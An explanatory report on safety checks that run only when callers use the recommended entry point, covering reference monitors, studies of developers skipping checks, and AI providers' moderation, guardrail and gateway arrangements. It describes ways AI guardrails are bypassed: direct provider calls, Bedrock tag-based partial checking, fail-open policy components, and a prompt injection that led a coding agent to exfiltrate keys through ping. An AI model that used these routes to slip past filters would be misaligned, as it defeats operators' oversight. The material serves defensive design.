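# Safety checks that run only when callers use the recommended entry point

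## What it means for a safety check to depend on the caller

Software often protects resources such as databases, payment systems and language models by checking requests before they go through. Some of these checks run on every request, but others run only when the programmer, whether a person or an AI system, has written the request in the recommended way. A request written another way gets the same service without the check.

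Suppose a company's engineers write a function called `safe_ask` for staff who use a language model. It screens each prompt for customers' card numbers, sends the prompt to the model, and screens the reply before returning it. The support team builds its help-desk tool on `safe_ask`. The sales team instead copies an example from the model provider's website, and the example calls the model through the provider's client library, the code it publishes for sending requests. Every prompt from sales now reaches the model unscreened, and no error message appears, because the code works as written.

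Calls like the one in sales are easy to find in real code. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) reports that 291 of 692 projects, or 42%, contained calls to a language model with no proper limits on length, time, retries or cost. Often the developer had called the provider's library directly, left out the protective settings and assumed that the infrastructure would cope. The paper recommends a single gateway function with strict defaults. This is sound advice, but if developers can still bypass the gateway, it will protect only the calls that go through it, just like `safe_ask`.

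A *caller* is any code, person or AI agent that asks a system to do something. An *entry point* is a function, endpoint, command or product surface through which a caller can reach a capability. The model in the example has two, `safe_ask` and the client library. `safe_ask` is a *wrapper*, a function that runs a check and then calls the underlying service for the caller. An *enforcement point* is a place where a check runs and the system can refuse the request.

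The screening inside `safe_ask` is a *voluntary check*. It runs only if callers follow the convention of using the recommended entry point. The separate moderation services that some AI providers offer to developers are also voluntary checks. A *mandatory check* is enforced by the system's architecture and runs on every route to the capability, whatever the caller does. The company could make its check mandatory by taking the model's access key away from both teams and keeping it on a server that screens all traffic to the model. The server could run the existing screening code unchanged, and the code copied by sales would fail because it would no longer have a key.

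Designers also have to decide what happens when a check breaks. A system *fails open* if the action goes ahead when the check is missing or broken, and *fails closed* if it refuses the action. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional component that fails open in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The component asks a language model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the model's reply is empty or unreadable, the component returns "allow". Five of its six possible outcomes let the action through. Two later safeguards would fail closed if they received an error, but the component has already turned the error into an approval.

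A programmer can write a wrapper that fails closed. For example, `safe_ask` might refuse all requests while its screening service is down. But this has no effect on sales, because a voluntary check always fails open for a caller who leaves it out.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea of a check that callers cannot skip is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them might write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the solution proposed by an expert panel, a *reference monitor* that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be "tamper proof", must "always be invoked", and must be "small enough to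 be subject to analysis and tests", so that people can verify that it works in all cases.

In explaining "always be invoked", Anderson says that if a system suspends checking for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper proof and small enough to verify. In the example, the sales team's tool has therefore become a security component, although nobody decided that it should. To be sure that no card numbers leak, the company would now have to examine that tool, and every other program that calls the model directly, as strictly as the screening function.

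The report tests a real machine, Honeywell's HIS 635, against these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, acting as a reference monitor of a sort. But programs had to go through the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write files, and most of GCOS III ran in a mode that suspended the memory check, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

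Anderson does allow that a secure database query system could run on such a machine if the query system checked all references to the data and users had access only to its facilities, with no way to write their own programs. He adds that the people who built and maintained the system would have to be trustworthy. A wrapper can therefore serve as a mandatory check if callers have nothing else to call.

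Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the property its usual name, *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant the rule to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they were wary of systems that reuse an earlier approval to save time, since the permission may have changed. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply the rule to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. They also insist on a check at every access, not just the first. Modern operating systems apply the rule, within limits, when a program opens a file.

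Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why a design should deny access by default. When a mechanism lists what to permit, a mistake blocks a legitimate user, who complains, but when it lists what to forbid, an omission allows access and nobody notices. The missing screen in the sales tool is the second kind of mistake.

Voluntary checks do have some value on this account. The paper describes systems that have no real protection but do have features to prevent mistakes, perhaps enough that any breach is likely to be deliberate. Saltzer and Schroeder refuse to call that security. They also recommend putting a new function in a library rather than in the shared core of the system when either is possible, because anything all users share must satisfy every one of them, while a user who distrusts a library can do without it. This is good advice for a convenience, but a check meant to bind its callers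 is defective if they can do without it. Sharing still has a real drawback, since a bug in the company's screening server would stop both teams at once. Such drawbacks may help explain why, according to Smith (2012) in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, least privilege became a staple of security practice while complete mediation "failed to thrive".

### A practical test

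A tester can find out whether a check is voluntary by deleting the call to it from one caller and leaving everything else unchanged, including the passwords and the network. The tester then sends a request the check should refuse, such as a prompt with an invented card number. If the action still happens, the check was voluntary.

Sending the invented card number through `safe_ask` is a different test, which measures how well the screen recognises card numbers. A team can get a perfect score on it every night without learning anything about sales.

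One success by the stripped-down caller proves that the check is voluntary, but a refusal shows only that this caller could not get through by this route. Anderson made the same complaint about "tiger teams", the specialists whom organisations hired to break into their own systems. If a team failed to get in, the security of the system was still unknown. To call a check mandatory, somebody has to list all the routes and show that each one goes through the check.

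Reading the code is a poor way to find missing checks because, as Weng and colleagues point out, a missing check leaves no trace there. To identify what was missing, they studied 496 call sites (places where a program calls a language model) in 40 open-source agent systems. One AI agent listed what each call site ought to enforce, using a description of its purpose and never seeing the code. Another extracted what the code did enforce, without seeing that list, and human reviewers checked the work. They found that 82% of the call sites had checks in code both before and after the call, but only 5.3% enforced everything on the list.

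### Checks that never ran and checks that judged wrongly

A harmful action can get past a safeguard because the check gave the wrong answer or because it never ran. Only the second case is the subject here. A better screening model would help with wrong answers, but not when the caller never runs it.

MITRE's *CWE-693*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, distinguishes three kinds of protection failure. Protection is "missing" when the product has no defence against a type of attack, and "insufficient" when it defends against only part of what it should. The sales tool fits the third category, "ignored", in which a mechanism exists and is in active use but the developer has not applied it on some path through the code.

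The same division appears in records of flaws in authorization, the check that a user has permission for an action. CIRCL's *Missing Authorization*, a page in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links 15,577 reported vulnerabilities to products that performed no such check. GCVE's *Incorrect Authorization*, the corresponding page in a second database, links 6,263 to products that performed the check incorrectly. This ratio of about five to two suggests that missing checks are not rare compared with faulty ones. It does not measure how often developers skip a recommended function, since many of the products may not have had one.

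In the agent systems that Weng and colleagues studied, by contrast, partial checks were more common than missing ones. The code failed to meet 63% of the expected constraints. It only partly covered 39% and had nothing corresponding to another 15%. Some of the partial cases are still omissions in the sense used here, because in 101 of the 1,697 gaps the check held on the main path but not on others. For instance, the coding agent SWE-agent enforced a limit of one action per reply for only one reply format.

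A safety check can fail because its rules are wrong or because nothing enforces its decision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its rules let the network command `ping` run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recounts that instructions hidden in a code file could lead the agent to read secret keys and send them out through `ping`. The rules applied in that case, but they were wrong. When Weng and colleagues tested Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, its policy engine correctly denied a click on every run, but the code that performed the clicks never read the decision. Skyvern had no enforcement point on that path, so for anyone relying on the check, the result was the same as if it had never run.

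### Why small omission rates add up

If a program has *n* call sites and each includes the check with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all of them include it is *p*ⁿ. If developers remember the check 98% of the time, a program with 50 call sites has about a 36% chance of full coverage (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and one with 200 call sites has less than a 2% chance. To have a 95% chance of covering all 50, developers would need to remember the check about 99.9% of the time.

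The call sites are probably not independent, because programmers and coding agents copy code. Suppose the 50 call sites come from five templates, each copied ten times, and each template has a 98% chance of including the check. The chance that every call site includes the check is then 0.98⁵, or about 90%. The average number of unchecked call sites is one whether or not code is copied, but with copying, most programs have none and a few have ten or more.

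Weng and colleagues found evidence that omissions cluster. The share of unmet constraints ranged from 33% in the best system to 85% in the worst, and ten recurring patterns accounted for 99% of the gaps. Copying can also cause problems later, because a fix has to reach every copy. In gpt-researcher, an agent that writes research reports, an earlier fix had added a sanitizer, code that strips out dangerous content, to two of the components that display text. A third, similar component did not get the sanitizer, and a malicious script ran there in all five trials.

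So the 36% figure is an illustration, not a forecast. But regardless of how call sites are copied from one another, if each has a 98% chance of being checked, then on average one in 50 will be unchecked.

### The argument for mandatory checks

The case for moving a check out of the caller's hands has four premises.

1. Some callers will leave out a voluntary check.
2. One unchecked route is enough for the harm.
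3. The designers can move the check to a point that every route must cross.
4. That point has enough information to decide correctly.

If callers do leave checks out and one omission is enough to cause the harm, a voluntary check cannot be relied on to prevent it. The claim that a mandatory check would do better depends on the other two premises, so people may agree that voluntary checks are unreliable and still reject mandatory ones.

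Some callers clearly omit checks, though how many do is an open question. Missing authorization ranks fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from ninth a year earlier.

Whether one gap is enough depends on the harm. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, warns that an attacker needs only one way in, and that a single missed check can put a resource at risk. This is true when a single leak would expose a secret, or when an attacker is looking for the gap. It is less true when the harm grows with the number of unchecked requests, as with rude replies to customers, where screening 49 of 50 call sites removes most of the trouble. Many gaps are also harmless, although the premise requires only one dangerous gap. When Weng and colleagues traced their 1,697 gaps by hand, they found only 114, about 7%, where enforcing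 the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed a route to real harm.

The hard part of moving the check to a gate is making sure callers have no other path. *ACLE-MCP* (2026), a design for controlling the tools that AI agents use over a network, permits the gate to be any of several kinds of intermediary "provided alternate paths are prevented". *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims complete mediation for a program placed between an agent and its tools, but assumes the deployment offers no other path. Neither design can ensure this by itself, so whoever installs the gate has to close the other routes and keep them closed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows several enforcement points instead of a single gate, as long as together they cover every relevant action.

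The last premise may be the weakest. `safe_ask` runs inside the support team's tool, where a programmer can pass it the customer's identity and the purpose of the request, whereas a server between the company and the model receives a block of text. *Kairos* (2026) describes a design for a monitor that handles everything going into and out of an agent. The paper acknowledges that whether an action is authorized often depends on where an instruction came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that must answer yes or no immediately will therefore either block legitimate work or let attacks through. *Kairos* proposes letting the monitor hold an action back, for example by applying a change to a copy of a file that only the agent can see, and release or discard it later. This gives the monitor more information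 but delays the action, and somebody still has to write the policy by which the monitor decides.

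## How often human developers leave out a recommended check

Researchers tested the first premise, that some callers will leave out a voluntary check, on human programmers long before language models were common. Most of their evidence concerns cryptography and secure connections. The libraries for both offer a recommended way to call them and other ways that also run, and an analyst can often tell from the finished program which one the developer used. Choosing a weak encryption setting is not quite the same as skipping a check, but in both cases the code runs without an error and the protection is missing.

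### Why developers leave checks out

*The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) examines a check that programs should make whenever they open a secure connection. The server presents a certificate, a signed statement of which site it is. The program should confirm that the signature traces back to a trusted authority and that the name on the certificate matches the intended site. If it skips either step, someone who controls the local Wi-Fi can pose as a bank or a shop and read whatever the program sends.

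The team tested payment libraries, banking apps, chat programs and other software outside the web browser. They diverted each program's connections to their own server, which presented false certificates and a genuine one belonging to a different site. When a program connected anyway, the team examined its code to find out why. These case studies don't show how common such failures are overall, but they are good evidence about the causes.

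The team found that developers sometimes switched the check off to test a program against a server that had no proper certificate, then forgot to switch it back on before release. They suspect this happened at Chase, a large US bank. Its Android app replaced the standard check with code that returned without verifying who had issued the certificate. The app still contained a call to the real check, but at a point the program could never reach.

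Other developers did not know that the check was their job. Java had several interfaces for opening a secure connection. `HttpsURLConnection` compared the names automatically, while the lower-level `SSLSocketFactory` skipped the comparison by default and raised no error. In this report's terms, the first was a wrapper and the second bypassed it. The warning about this was deep in a reference guide. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a widely used library, called the lower-level interface and made no comparison of its own, so programs built on it, including Amazon's library for managing rented servers, also lacked the check.

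Misunderstanding an option can have the same effect. Developers of Amazon's PHP payment library set an option to "true" to turn on the name check. PHP converted this to 1, but the correct value was 2, which was already the default, so their setting disabled the check. PayPal made the same mistake in April 2012 while repairing code that had disabled certificate checks altogether.

Other developers knew about the check and turned it off because it was in their way. One payment module in ZenCart, a program for running online shops, had certificate checking turned off for "compatibility" with some Windows servers, according to a comment in its code. On forums, programmers shared instructions for disabling the check and thanked one another for them.

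A reminder might help a developer who forgot the check, and a safer default would help one who did not know about it, but neither will stop one who does not want it. The code often does not show which of these reasons applies. The documentation for Python's `urllib` carried a bright pink warning that the library did not validate certificates, and Georgiev and colleagues still found the library in software that handled payments. The programmers may have missed the warning or ignored it.

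### How common the mistakes are in mobile apps

Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) reported the best-known rate in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*. They downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's store in mid-2012 and kept those that used Android's cryptographic functions themselves, not just through common third-party libraries. Their tool, CryptoLint, traced backwards from each cryptographic call to find where its key and settings came from, then checked them against six rules, such as never using a fixed encryption key. Of the 11,748 apps it could analyse, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

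The most common violation came from a default. When a developer asked for the well-regarded AES cipher without saying how to apply it to a long message, Android used a method called ECB. ECB turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of output, which leaves patterns in the data visible. This happened in 5,656 apps, almost half the sample. The official documentation did not mention the default, and Egele and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers were unaware of it. Another 2,000 apps asked for ECB by name, so ignorance of the default cannot explain those cases.

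The 88% is the share of apps with at least one bad call, not the share of calls that were wrong. The paper's tally of the most common encryption settings is closer to a per-call rate. About 56% of the 15,598 uses it lists were ECB. In 39% of the listed uses, the developer named only the cipher and left the rest to the default.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Dark Reading's *Popular Android Apps Vulnerable* reports on a study by German researchers who found potentially unsafe connection code in 1,074 of 13,500 free Android apps. That is about 8%, far lower than 88%, but it is a share of all the apps examined, whether or not they had any occasion to make the mistake. By the same measure, the 10,327 apps that CryptoLint flagged were only about 7% of those Egele and colleagues downloaded. Developers can only leave out a check they need, so the 88% figure is the relevant one for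 the premise about callers.

iOS seems to have been little better. Feichtner's *A Comparative Study of Misapplied Crypto in Android and iOS* cites earlier work that found security problems in 82% of the iOS apps it checked.

### From flagged code to harm

All these rates come from tools that look for suspicious code, which may be harmless. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) object in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that the studies reporting misuse in 87% to 96% of Android apps with cryptography had not examined whether the findings were valid or how serious they were. According to Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*, researchers took apart 28 apps by hand after testing them with the tool Crylogger and found that attackers could exploit 14, though some of the attacks required first gaining extra privileges on the phone.

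Egele and colleagues confirmed harm in a few cases. One game with at least 50 million installations encrypted its traffic with a key stored in the app, and they used that key to decrypt the traffic. But a count of apps gives this game the same weight as one that hardly anybody plays, so the share of apps with a flaw may be well above or below the share of users exposed to it.

The tools also miss some misuse. CryptoLint could not inspect code compiled outside Android's usual format or encryption that developers had written themselves. In *From base cases to backdoors*, Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025) collected 140,431 cryptographic calls from 20,508 Android apps, sorted them by complexity and examined 5,704 by hand. Popular tools failed on even mildly unconventional code, and some of the code was evasive. Counts of flagged code can therefore overstate harm and still understate misuse.

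### Whether better interfaces and documentation help

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on whether a different library would have prevented the mistakes, which surveys of finished code cannot establish. The researchers assigned 256 Python programmers, mostly at random, to one of five cryptographic libraries and gave them short tasks, such as encrypting a text or storing a key safely. Three of the libraries were designed for ease of use and left the programmer fewer security decisions.

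The simpler libraries did lead to safer code. On tasks that used a single secret key, working solutions written with them had 11 to 25 times the odds of being secure compared with those written with PyCrypto, the most popular library. The gain depended on using only the simple part of the library. One of the three, cryptography.io, has a high-level layer called "recipes" and a low-level layer called "hazmat". Tasks that needed separate public and private keys mostly required the low-level layer, and on those tasks its advantage over PyCrypto largely disappeared.

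A safe library was also of little use to people who could not get it to work. Keyczar had the best security results, but its users produced only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure. Many complained bitterly about its documentation. In a real project they would probably have switched to something else, and the paper warns that missing features may drive developers back to the riskier libraries.

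Good documentation and code examples helped participants write code that worked, but did not make it more secure. Eleven PyCrypto users encrypted data with DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them named blog posts or forum answers that contained insecure code. For about 20% of the tasks, the participant wrote insecure code but believed it was secure. The hardest task was checking a certificate, where 22% of attempts worked and none was secure.

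These programmers may well have done better than most developers would. Acar and colleagues sent more than 52,000 invitations, offered no pay and attracted people who were more active than average on GitHub, the code-sharing site. They also told participants that users of the imaginary app might be in danger. Every task called for cryptography, so the experiment could not test whether developers would recognise the need for it.

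Developers also have this difficulty outside cryptography. In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, Brun, Lin and colleagues gave 129 developers puzzles involving 22 Python interfaces. The developers were significantly less able to reason correctly about an interface when it had a hidden hazard. An earlier experiment with 109 Java programmers had the same result.

Acar and colleagues also cite work by Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt that compared web applications built to the same specification with different frameworks, the ready-made code that programmers build on. Protections that the framework applied automatically improved security, but programmers readily forgot or neglected those they had to apply by hand.

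### Finding missing checks by comparing call sites

A missing check leaves no trace in the code that should contain it, so one way to find it is to look at similar code elsewhere. If one piece of code checks a user's permission before a sensitive operation and another performs the same operation without checking, the second may contain a mistake.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *PeX*, applied this idea to the kernel of Linux, the core of the operating system. The kernel then had more than 15 million lines of code and no document setting out which operations needed which permission checks. Their tool, also called PeX, worked this out from the code:

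1. It took 196 known permission checks and searched for wrappers around them, finding 88 more.
2. It looked for functions that the kernel called, in at least one place, only after a check, and treated these as probably sensitive.
3. It traced the routes by which an ordinary program could reach each sensitive function and flagged any that lacked the expected check.

One discovery concerned symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files. When a program reads a symbolic link in the usual way, the kernel checks whether the program has permission. The XFS file system had another command that read links through the same internal function but without this check. A program allowed to issue commands of that kind could therefore read links it had no permission to read. Kernel developers confirmed that the check was missing, although some argued that the command was safe because it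 already required an administrator's privilege.

PeX produced about 2,000 groups of warnings. After reviewing them by hand, the researchers reported 36 errors, of which kernel developers confirmed 14. Two of the 14 were redundant checks, and the other 12 were missing or inconsistent checks. One of those 12 allowed programs to interfere with the kernel's random number generator, which encryption software relies on. The developers declined to fix nine of the reported errors because they did not think anybody could exploit them.

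Many warnings were false because a function that follows a check in one place does not always need it in another. In two cases, the developers replied that the "missing" check applied only to loading firmware and kernel extensions. Nobody had documented this limit, and Zhang and colleagues found other kernel code that used the check more widely. The method also cannot detect a check that every caller omits, because it works by comparing callers. In the earlier example, a comparison could expose the sales team's tool only because the support team used `safe_ask`.

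Lu, Pakki and Wu (2019) used a related method that compares how similar pieces of kernel code test important values before using them. They found 278 missing checks and submitted a fix for each, and the maintainers accepted 151. Both kernel studies found missing checks in code that specialists write and review, but neither can give an omission rate because neither establishes how many places needed a check.

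### Newer evidence and language-model applications

The problem has persisted in newer kinds of software. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 507 Android apps that control robots, drones and similar devices. The researchers' tool reported 12,975 cases of misuse. They checked a sample by hand and found that about 81% were genuine, which suggests an average of around 20 genuine cases per app. This average doesn't show how many apps were affected, so it can't be compared with the 88% from 2013.

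Li and colleagues argue that many of these mistakes are deliberate compromises. Encryption can delay live video, and standard certificates are awkward to use when a drone has no internet connection, so developers send the video unprotected or store a fixed key in the app. This is plausible, but they infer it from the code, and a programmer who copied an old library without thinking would leave much the same code. The consequences can be serious either way. A fixed key in an app for a four-legged robot made by Unitree allowed attackers to recover the owner's Wi-Fi password, and the company confirmed the flaw.

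*LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a comparable figure for applications built on language models. The researchers studied 181 Android apps that use language models and could bypass at least one restriction in 127 of them (70%). The restrictions included limits on the number of questions, the permitted topics and harmful content. The developers of these 127 apps had included a restriction but put it where a determined user could avoid it. The researchers partly blame the lack of a standard, secure way to connect a mobile app to a model, which can lead developers to call the provider directly.

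The 70% is therefore a rate of avoidable restrictions, not the share of developers who leave moderation out. It is unclear whether anybody has counted how many open-source language-model applications call a moderation or guardrail service. Such a count would need care, because an application with no moderation call in its code may rely on a filter that the model's provider runs on every request.

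## Checks that AI providers leave to the developer

AI providers run some safety filters on every request and leave many others to the developer. To get the optional ones, a developer may have to call a separate service, add a parameter to each request or keep a default setting. These arrangements change often, so a description of any provider's filters needs a date. Google, for example, used to turn on a set of filters by default and now leaves them off.

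### OpenAI's moderation service

OpenAI's free moderation endpoint classifies text and images by type of harm, such as harassment, self-harm or violence. According to OpenAI's guide as of November 2026, it returns a set of scores and an overall flag for the content a developer sends. The endpoint is separate from the models that write replies, so their replies are the same whether or not the developer calls it or acts on the flag.

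By then, developers could also request the scores with a reply by adding a `moderation` parameter. This saves a separate call, but the check is still voluntary and blocks nothing by itself. The model writes its reply as usual, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. If an application streams the reply, showing the words as the model produces them, the scores arrive only after the full text, when the user may already have read everything a filter should have stopped.

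The moderation step can also fail, and the response then contains an error instead of the scores. OpenAI's sample programs in Python, JavaScript and Java stop when this happens. The Ruby sample prints the result either way, so a developer who copies it has to know to add an error check.

### The classifiers OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI also screens requests to its newer models automatically, so the developer has nothing to switch on. *Safety checks*, in a version from June 2026, describes classifiers that sort requests to "GPT-5 and forward" by risk, and the November version sets out the same process. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue past a time limit, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI offers to relax the checks only through a special access programme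 for work in the life sciences.

This process responds mainly to repeated requests, so it may let an isolated one through. OpenAI may also hold back a streamed reply while it runs further checks on a suspect user, and cancel the reply if the checks fail. In November 2026 the restrictions concerned risky biological or chemical activity, so an application that has to keep out harassment still needs the moderation endpoint or a similar check.

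OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers send a *safety identifier*, a stable code for each end user, with every request. The code lets OpenAI block that one user. Without it, OpenAI may have to act against the whole organisation, so a company could lose its access because of a single customer. That risk gives developers a stronger incentive to send the code than any they have to use the moderation endpoint.

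Even a willing developer can fail to send the identifier everywhere, because it does not carry over between interfaces or sessions. A company that already sends it with text requests must add it separately to image requests and to each live voice session. Blocking a user also achieves little unless the company stops that user from opening new accounts.

### Guardrails in the Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, lets developers attach checks called guardrails. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* states that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a help-desk agent handed a refund request to a payments agent, an input guardrail on the payments agent would not run.

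Tool guardrails run only on the function tools that the developer has attached them to. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an undated guide to the JavaScript version, adds that they do not run on tools hosted by OpenAI or on the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing code. The built-in tools are among those an agent could do the most damage with.

By default, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the model, to save time, so the model may already have used a tool when the guardrail blocks a request. A developer can make the model wait for the guardrail by setting `runInParallel` to false. One of the guide's examples uses this setting and is meant to block requests for help with maths homework, but its test is reversed, so it triggers when the request is *not* homework.

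OpenAI advises developers to put a check next to the tool that causes the side effect rather than rely only on guardrails attached to agents. It also warns that applications built with the SDK do not inherit the automatic review in Codex, its coding agent. That review does not come with the model, though a developer who has seen it work in Codex might reasonably expect it to.

A separate OpenAI library wraps the SDK's ordinary agent in a class called `GuardrailAgent`, which loads guardrails from a configuration file. In October 2025 OpenAI described it as a "drop-in replacement". These guardrails do not run if a developer continues to use the ordinary class.

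### One request under two arrangements

Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out AI models, offers the same check in both voluntary and mandatory forms. A Bedrock guardrail is a named set of filters. Suppose the company with the support and sales teams uses Bedrock and has created a guardrail that blocks card numbers. The support team's program names this guardrail in every request. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what follows:

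1. Bedrock checks the prompt against all the filters at once.
2. If a filter objects, Bedrock returns a prepared message and discards the model's work.
3. Otherwise, Bedrock checks the model's reply, and it replaces the reply or masks part of it if a filter objects.
4. If nothing is wrong, the program receives the reply unchanged.

Amazon Bedrock lets developers send a request without naming a guardrail, the filter that checks prompts. AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* reference page lists the guardrail's identifier as not required. Suppose a company's support team names a guardrail that blocks card numbers, but its sales team's program doesn't name one. The guardrail stops a support prompt containing a card number, while the same prompt from the sales program reaches the model. The monitoring company Datadog checks its customers' settings for this gap. Its *IAM customer managed policies should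 enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* warns that callers can bypass the guardrail unless an access policy requires it.

AWS introduced such policies in March 2025. An administrator can write a rule that makes Bedrock reject any request that does not specify the required guardrail (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, 2025). The sales program would then stop with an access error until somebody added the missing parameter.

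AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a second method, which became generally available in April 2026. An administrator chooses a guardrail once, and Bedrock applies it to every model call in the organisation. The sales team's code runs unchanged, and Bedrock finds the card number and returns the prepared message, as it did for support. If a developer names another guardrail in the request, Bedrock applies both and enforces the stricter setting, so developers can add protection but not remove it.

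The administrator still has to decide how much of each prompt to check. Bedrock lets callers tag the part of a prompt that needs checking, and AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* says that guardrails skip everything else. This saves time and money when a prompt includes long documents that the developer trusts, but it would also let the sales team tag a greeting and leave the card number unchecked. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* therefore recommends checking everything unless the administrator trusts callers to tag the right content.

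AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, a January 2026 tutorial for its European cloud, tells administrators to set the policy to "ignore" the tags if they want to prevent this bypass. But the sample policy below that advice is set to "honor", so an administrator who copies it will have a mandatory guardrail that callers can avoid. The tutorial also requires administrators to repeat the account-level setting in every region where they want it to apply.

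The mandatory version fails closed, so one incorrect guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock call across the target organisation fail, according to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*. AWS suggests trying a policy on a few accounts first.

Strict enforcement can also lead people to make exceptions. In *Access Denied*, a question on AWS's support forum, a customer could not get an agent to work with a guardrail. The answer, which an AWS support engineer reviewed, lists a known limitation as one possible cause: Bedrock's agents make several model calls, and some don't specify the guardrail that the 2025 type of policy requires. The answer suggests giving the agent separate permissions that don't include this requirement. The agent then works, but its calls can go unchecked. The 2026 method should avoid this problem because Bedrock adds the guardrail itself.

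### Filters that depend on a default setting

According to Microsoft's undated documentation, default safety policies apply to all OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service, except Whisper, which transcribes speech. For text, these policies block hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content of medium severity or higher in both prompts and replies, and the program receives an error. Any customer may change the thresholds, but Microsoft states elsewhere that turning these content filters off requires its approval. A separate filter for prompt attacks, which are attempts to get the model to break its rules, is also on by default, but any customer may turn it off.

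An agent on Azure normally inherits the guardrail of the model it uses, but according to Microsoft's guide, a guardrail assigned to the agent completely overrides the model's. A developer who assigns one may therefore weaken the agent's protection. On Bedrock, the stricter of the two settings would apply.

Google chose the opposite default for its Gemini models. As of October 2026, *Safety settings* lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks (also called prompt attacks). For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off unless the developer sets a threshold. An older Google page listed the default as blocking content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe.

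Both versions advise developers to change the settings only if their application consistently requires it. A developer who followed this advice on an older model and then upgraded would have lost the filters without changing any safety setting. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* could also mislead a developer who checked the default. Its main text says the filters are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but an example further down still labels "medium and above" as the default.

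### Gateways

A *gateway* is a server that passes requests from a company's applications to one or more AI providers. It is a natural place for a check because many programs can share it. But the check may be optional, and it can cover only the traffic that the gateway receives.

LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, can send the content of each request to an outside guardrail service and enforce the service's answer. According to LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, as of December 2026, a caller applies a guardrail by naming it in the request. The person running the gateway can instead set `default_on`, so that callers don't have to name it. The supported endpoints are listed as chat, text completion, image generation, speech, transcription, the ranking of search results and Anthropic's message format, as well as endpoints that LiteLLM merely passes through. According to the page, embeddings,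 which turn text into numbers for search, are also supported, but they are missing from the detailed list. A company that sends customer records to an embedding model should test whether the guardrail runs there.

If the guardrail service fails, LiteLLM rejects the request by default. An operator can instead let requests through when the service is unreachable, or after any error. LiteLLM calls the second option a complete bypass on failure and advises against it when the guardrail is a hard security boundary.

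Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, offers a similar product called AI Gateway. Liao says in an undated company post, *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, that customers switch on the guardrails in the gateway's settings. They choose whether to check prompts, replies or both, and whether to block harmful content or only flag it. In Liao's example, a user asks OpenAI's GPT-4o mini how to steal company data without being detected. The gateway blocks the prompt, so OpenAI never receives it and doesn't charge the customer. At the time of the post, the guardrails worked only with text models.

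As with the screening server in the first example, either product's guardrail is mandatory only if the company keeps all provider keys on the gateway and its programs have no older or parallel endpoint to use instead.

### Downloadable models

Cloudflare's guardrails use Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to classify harmful prompts and replies. Anyone can download Llama Guard and run it alongside another model, but nothing in that model's weights requires this check.

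When a developer of open models publishes a filter alongside the weights, whoever runs the model can delete the filter because they control the computer. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken it with further training.

A company that hosts a downloaded model can still make a filter mandatory for its own staff and customers by giving them access only through a server that runs the filter. Buying the filter from a cloud provider does not make it mandatory. AWS's guardrails, for example, work with a self-hosted model only if the company's own code makes a separate call to `ApplyGuardrail`.

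### Checks that belong to the product

Some checks require no action from the developer. Google keeps a second layer of protection active on Gemini whatever the adjustable filters are set to. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms this layer covers.

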